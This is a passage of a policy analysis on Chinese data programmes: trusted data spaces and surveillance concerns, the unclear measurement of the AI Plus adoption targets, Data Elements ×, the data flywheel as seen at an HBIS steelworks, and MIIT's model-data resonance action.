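A trusted data space is a shared system in which organisations agree on rules for using each other's data. It can let them avoid handing over raw records. In one possible design, a hospital keeps its scans on its own computers, a developer sends in its training software, and only the trained model comes out. The developer never gets a copy of the scans, so it can't resell them.

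The NDA's *可信数据空间发展行动计划（2024—2028年）* (2024) sets a target of more than 100 trusted data spaces by 2028, including ones for companies, industries and cities. In the Dataset Plan, the NDA encourages dataset builders to use them. Xiamen offers up to 10 million yuan for data space projects, twice its limit for a dataset.

Lin doubted in 2025 that the technology could spread quickly, because it uses a lot of resources, moves data slowly and depends on common standards across industries. Meeting the target of 100 spaces wouldn't resolve this doubt, since little data could be passing through them. Keeping the scans in the hospital doesn't remove every privacy risk either, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. Someone still has to check the model's output.

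### Who else can see the data

Writing for the Jamestown Foundation in June 2026, Samantha Hoffman argued that the systems that help developers find and pay for data could also help the state watch and control people. Hoffman cites the national platform's shared catalogue and the data exchanges. The exchanges log transactions and, under the 2021 Data Security Law, must give data to the police and state security agencies on demand. The Dataset Plan's fields also include public security and social credit.

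Hoffman also notes that the phrase "physically distributed, logically centralised", which the NDA uses for its platform, goes back to a 2015 government plan for sharing data between departments. Officials built the social credit system's information-sharing network on the same principle. In Hoffman's view, the programme is meant to serve both economic development and political control, and the control is built into the way the state defines, catalogues and traces data.

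The NDA's stated aims, such as better models, a larger data industry and returns for suppliers, are almost entirely economic. Those aims would require many of the same tools as surveillance. A buyer needs a catalogue to find a dataset, a supplier needs records of use to claim payment, and a developer needs to know where data came from in case someone has tampered with it. Logs and catalogues are therefore weak evidence of a plan for surveillance.

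The legal duty to hand over data is stronger evidence of what the state could do, but it predates the plan. The police could already demand records from a hospital. A national catalogue would make it easier for them to learn which hospital to ask, and linking datasets could reveal things about a person that no single dataset contains. Hoffman doesn't cite a case in which the police obtained training data through the platform.

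The plan's safeguards would do little to prevent it. The NDA forbids the illegal collection or use of sensitive data, but that doesn't cover demands the law allows. It also tells dataset builders to guard against bias and discrimination, but doesn't name anyone people could complain to. A separate plan on secure data circulation, published by gov.cn, requires organisations to identify and declare "important data" and accept inspections. These rules may well stop a careless company from leaking medical records, but the authorities also learn from the declarations who holds the most sensitive data.

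Trusted data spaces could offer more protection if they let the hospital refuse particular uses and kept the scans out of any central store. But the hospital would still be subject to the Data Security Law, so the technical limits would restrict developers much more than they would restrict the police.

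## How data supply is tied to the AI adoption targets

The government wants more and better data so that AI will spread through the economy. In the AI Plus opinions, the State Council aims for the adoption rate (普及率) of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for their users with some independence. The goal for 2035, which has no number, is for China to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

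CSET's English translation omits "and other applications" (等应用), which makes the target look narrower than it is. It also renders the same Chinese term as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030.

### Seventy per cent of what?

The State Council did not say what the adoption targets are a share of or how to measure them. Officials could count people, households, firms or devices. They would also have to decide whether someone who owns an AI phone but never uses an agent counts as an adopter. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney noted the lack of guidance on measurement but thought the tight deadline would push institutions to start AI projects quickly.

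Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 50 firms with 600 employees between them, and 4,000 phones, computers, cars and machines:

| Measure | Number | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who used an AI assistant in the past month | 750 | 1,000 | 75% |
| Adults who use one every day | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Firms that use AI in their work | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| Employees who work for those firms | 450 | 600 | 75% |
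| Devices with AI built in | 1,600 | 4,000 | 40% |

The town has already met the 2027 target if officials count monthly users, but is less than halfway there if they count firms. Weighting firms by employees raises the rate to 75%, because the 15 firms that use AI are the largest.

No official definition of the rate appears to be public. Officials have published several figures on AI use, but they have not presented any of them as progress towards 70%. The NDA's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put the number of people using generative AI at about 250 million at the end of 2024, or about 18% of China's population. That figure predates the target and is now nearly two years old.

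A more recent figure covers industrial firms above the official size threshold. Ke Jixin, a vice minister at MIIT, said in July 2026 that their AI adoption rate had passed 30%, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site. Ke used the State Council's term for adoption rate, 普及率, but his figure excluded small factories, shops, farms and households. The announcement also did not explain how much AI a firm has to use to count as an adopter. If the national target referred to these firms, their rate would have to more than double by 2027.

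Officials also publish the volume of AI use. Xinhua reported that China's daily token use had passed 140 trillion by March 2026. That is roughly 100,000 tokens a day per person, far more than most people would use by chatting. A few companies running agents all day could account for much of it, so the total doesn't show how widely AI has spread.

The government repeated the general aim in its March 2026 work report. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) mentions faster application of terminals and agents but does not give an adoption rate.

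### The older plan for using data

The NDA and 16 other bodies published Data Elements × in January 2024. It is dated 31 December 2023, almost 20 months before the AI Plus opinions. The multiplication sign stands for the idea that data makes labour, capital and other inputs more productive. Unlike coal, data can be reused, so several companies can use the same weather records for different purposes.

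The *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×" (2024–2026)* (2024), by the National Data Administration and its partners, lists three problems: poor data quality, obstacles to data circulation, and too little use of data. It selects 12 fields in which to tackle them: manufacturing, agriculture, commerce, transport, finance, science and technology, culture and tourism, healthcare, emergency management, weather services, urban governance, and green development.

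The plan runs until the end of 2026 and has three main numerical goals:

- more than 300 exemplary uses of data that others can copy
- average growth of over 20% a year in the data industry
- a doubling of data trading

None of these goals requires AI. A port could use shipping data to avoid collisions, or an insurer could use weather data to price a policy, without training a large model.

The plan already covered AI. Its data supply section calls for high-quality datasets to train large models. The science section adds collections of text and basic scientific data for the same purpose, and the culture section encourages large models trained on cultural material.

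The published results only partly match the goals. Data trading would have to grow by about 26% a year to double in three years. GMT8 Press reported a 39.8% rise in 2025, so growth of about 20% in each of the other two years would be enough. This assumes that the NDA uses the same measure and counts from 2023, but the plan doesn't specify a baseline.

Xinhua reported in 2025 that the data industry's market had more than doubled over 2021–2025. Doubling in five years requires growth of only about 15% a year, and three of those years came before the plan, so this figure can't show whether the industry has met the goal of 20% annual growth. The deadline is still a few weeks away, and no final count of the 300 uses appears to be public.

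No official successor to Data Elements × had appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing is a drive to develop and use data in ten industries, which the NDA described to Xinhua in October but didn't call a successor. Seven of the ten correspond to fields in Data Elements ×, while energy and power, education, and public utilities are new as separate headings. The NDA wants ways of managing and using data that suit AI, along with services that combine data, models and agents, so AI is much more central to the new drive than it was to the 2024 plan. The announcement contained no numerical targets.

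### How the flywheel joins the two plans

Data Elements × promotes more uses for data that organisations already hold, whereas in AI Plus the intended use determines which data is needed. This is a difference of emphasis, since the NDA also listed "demand-driven" among the principles of Data Elements ×.

In the Dataset Plan, the NDA combined the two approaches through what it calls the "data flywheel". An AI application shows what data a model needs, the data improves the model, and the better model makes the application more valuable. Running the model then produces more data, which can improve it again.

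In the National Data Administration's April draft, both programmes contribute to this loop. AI Plus would provide the uses, and demand from them would attract data. Data Elements × would help develop datasets further, which would encourage more use. The final version keeps the loop, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026). It also aligns the two programmes more closely, in the view of USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China (*NDA Released Implementation Plan for Advancing High-Quality Industry Datasets*).

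One working example is at Tangsteel, a steelworks in Hebei province that is part of the state-owned HBIS Group. According to a September 2026 report on Xinhua's Hebei site, operators enter the type of steel they want, and an AI agent then controls the converter, a vessel in which oxygen burns carbon out of molten iron. The agent manages the oxygen blowing, sampling and temperature checks, and the steel is ready about half an hour later.

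HBIS cleaned its production records to build a dataset, then trained and deployed a model. It adds readings from each new batch to the dataset. The company says the converter now meets its end-of-process target 90% of the time, and that developing a new high-end steel for cars takes three months instead of six. The article gives no earlier hit rate for comparison, and it doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of new sensors or better software.

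The loop can slow down even in a plant like this. Once a model runs every batch close to the settings it predicts are best, the new records may look much like the old ones and do little to improve it. Engineers would then need records of faults, unusual ores or deliberate experiments.

Using data to improve models, and models to generate more data, is harder across a whole industry. Even HBIS, which controls the converters, the records and the model, has trouble combining its own data because its plants have different equipment and record different measurements at different intervals. Qin Cuiya, who works on AI at a government-backed research institute in Hebei, told the site that companies' data teams often build datasets without considering what the model teams need. Companies also have a reason to keep process data from each other, since it can reveal how a steelmaker gets its results.

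### Manufacturing from 2024 to 2026

The change in policy is clear in manufacturing. In the 2024 plan, the NDA and its partners wanted manufacturers to combine data from design, testing and production, share it along supply chains and predict when machines would need maintenance. They mentioned generative design and unmanned equipment, but in the manufacturing section they didn't call for large models or datasets to train them.

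The State Council's AI Plus opinions then called for AI in every stage of industry, from design to operation, and for industries to turn more of their expertise into a reusable form. The AI + Manufacturing opinions, which MIIT and its partners issued in January 2026, made this more specific. Besides the 100 datasets, they set 2027 targets of 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 typical uses.

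MIIT and its partners also announced "model-data resonance" (模数共振), in which models and data are supposed to improve each other. Officials would list the data that industry models need and companies would prepare it, a process the ministries call using models to "draw out" data. Companies would then bring their data and model teams together to improve the models with that data. The ministries also wanted companies to appoint chief data officers.

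In March 2026 MIIT started pilots on collecting, pooling and using industrial data. China Electronics News reports that groups of companies and other organisations would run them. In steel and cars, a leading manufacturer would bring in suppliers, researchers and model developers. China Policy's *MIIT launches initiative to address data infrastructure bottlenecks* explains that China has plenty of industrial data, but that poor coordination between firms, platforms and regions makes much of it hard to use for training.

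The resonance action is the 20-industry campaign that MIIT and the NDA launched in April. According to Securities Times, it has seven sets of tasks and aims to have a loop of data, models and uses basically in place by the end of 2026. Eight months is very little time if companies have to agree on common data formats first. However, the official goals are flexible, since they call for "a batch" of datasets, models and uses.

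The action includes shared "resonance zones", where companies could exchange data, train models and develop agents. *New AI Model-data Resonance Initiative Launched* (Tang, 2026) reports that the zones should gradually become "intelligent agent factories". When MIIT and the NDA award projects and policy support, they will favour regions and companies that get good results.

Tying data supply to the adoption targets gives local officials a reason to take part. An MIIT official told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that the action has indicators and staged assessments, but the article doesn't list them. Cities could score well by supplying datasets that improve production, or simply by reporting a large number of datasets and agents.

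Provinces have started to adapt the action to their own industries. Shanxi chose industries including steel, coal, machine tools and aerospace, according to Taiyuan Daily. Qianlong, a local news site, reported that Beijing released its own plan in July. Hebei has developed 65 large models for industry and put large models to use in 84 settings, but those totals don't show how many factories use them or how often.

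### The competition

The 2024 plan also includes a competition for projects that make good use of data. It has local contests and a national final, which the organisers scheduled for September 2026. Guangdong's guide for entrants lists 17 tracks for 2026, 16 for particular fields and one for data infrastructure. Guangdong alone aimed for at least 100 good solutions from its contest.

Entries must already be in practical use, and the organisers want to match successful projects with customers. The competition gives the NDA a cheap way to find working examples, and it gives companies some publicity for projects they might otherwise keep to themselves.

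The 2026 competition tasks are more closely related to AI Plus than earlier ones. In manufacturing, entrants can build agents that diagnose faults, adjust processes or schedule production. Another task covers robots that adapt to their surroundings and work together. Xinjiang's guide has the same manufacturing tasks and lists support for AI development as a scoring criterion.

Guangdong's application form collects much of the information that the national dataset totals lack. Entrants must state how many high-quality datasets their project created and used, what they paid for data, who their customers are and what the project achieved. They also report how many tokens their organisation consumed and what share went to agents.

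If the NDA published these answers, researchers could check whether projects with more or better datasets achieved more. The sample would still be biased, because companies choose whether to enter and have an incentive to present their results well. It would provide little information about firms that tried to use industry data and gave up.

### Do the targets depend on industry datasets?

None of the main plans converts a number of datasets into an adoption rate, and their deadlines don't fit together well:

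| Plan | Deadline | Goal for data | Goal for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Elements × | End of 2026 | Double data trading | Over 300 exemplary uses of data |
| Model-data resonance action | End of 2026 | A batch of industry datasets | A batch of AI uses, models and agents |
| AI + Manufacturing opinions | 2027 | 100 datasets | 1,000 agents and 500 typical uses |
| AI Plus opinions | 2027 and 2030 | No number | Adoption above 70%, then 90% |
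| Dataset Plan | End of 2028 | A batch of industry datasets | A batch of showcase uses |

The AI + Manufacturing opinions come closest to showing how much data a given level of adoption requires, because they set targets for both datasets (100) and agents (1,000). But this ratio doesn't mean that each dataset will support ten agents. MIIT and its partners didn't explain which agents need which data, or how many factories the agents should reach.

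The Dataset Plan's deadline is a year after the first adoption target, which is set for 2027. Some of its datasets will be ready earlier, but the plan as a whole can contribute more to the 2030 target than to the 2027 one.

China might also reach 70% without industry datasets such as steelmakers' furnace records. A general assistant that helps people write emails doesn't need them. Many people will also get a smart terminal when they replace an old device, since the State Council's examples include AI phones and computers, connected cars, home devices and wearables. The government already subsidises purchases of digital and smart products, according to the commerce section of Guangdong's competition guide.

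Counting firms instead of people might not change this, because a factory could use the same assistant for invoices and meeting notes and still report that it had adopted AI. Ke's 30% figure may include many such firms.

Models for specialised uses, however, need a factory's own records. Lai Bowen, an AI manager at HBIS's digital business, told Xinhua's Hebei site that a company can buy computing power and train models, but can't buy the core data. Liu similarly argued in May that data from production lines, equipment and quality checks helps models understand industrial processes.

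Beijing's June list of datasets wanted by developers includes a use for each one. One entry is for three-dimensional design files, with text and images, to train models that reconstruct a design from an existing object or check whether a new design meets the rules. Public web pages probably don't contain enough of these files with accurate measurements.

Still, these examples show a need for specialised data more than a need for the NDA's programme. HBIS trained its model on its own records, so it didn't need a national platform or a data exchange. A smaller steelmaker without years of good records would benefit more from a shared dataset. But companies like HBIS would have to supply the data, and they have the most to lose by sharing it with a competitor.

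The State Council also aims for "broad and deep integration" of AI with its six priority fields by 2027, and industry datasets are more relevant to this aim than to the adoption rate. An agent that runs a steelworks' converter would be a good example of deep integration, unlike a chatbot in the steelworks' office. But because this aim has no numerical target, officials who have to report progress may prefer the adoption rate, which they could raise much faster with phones and assistants than with years of work on factory data.
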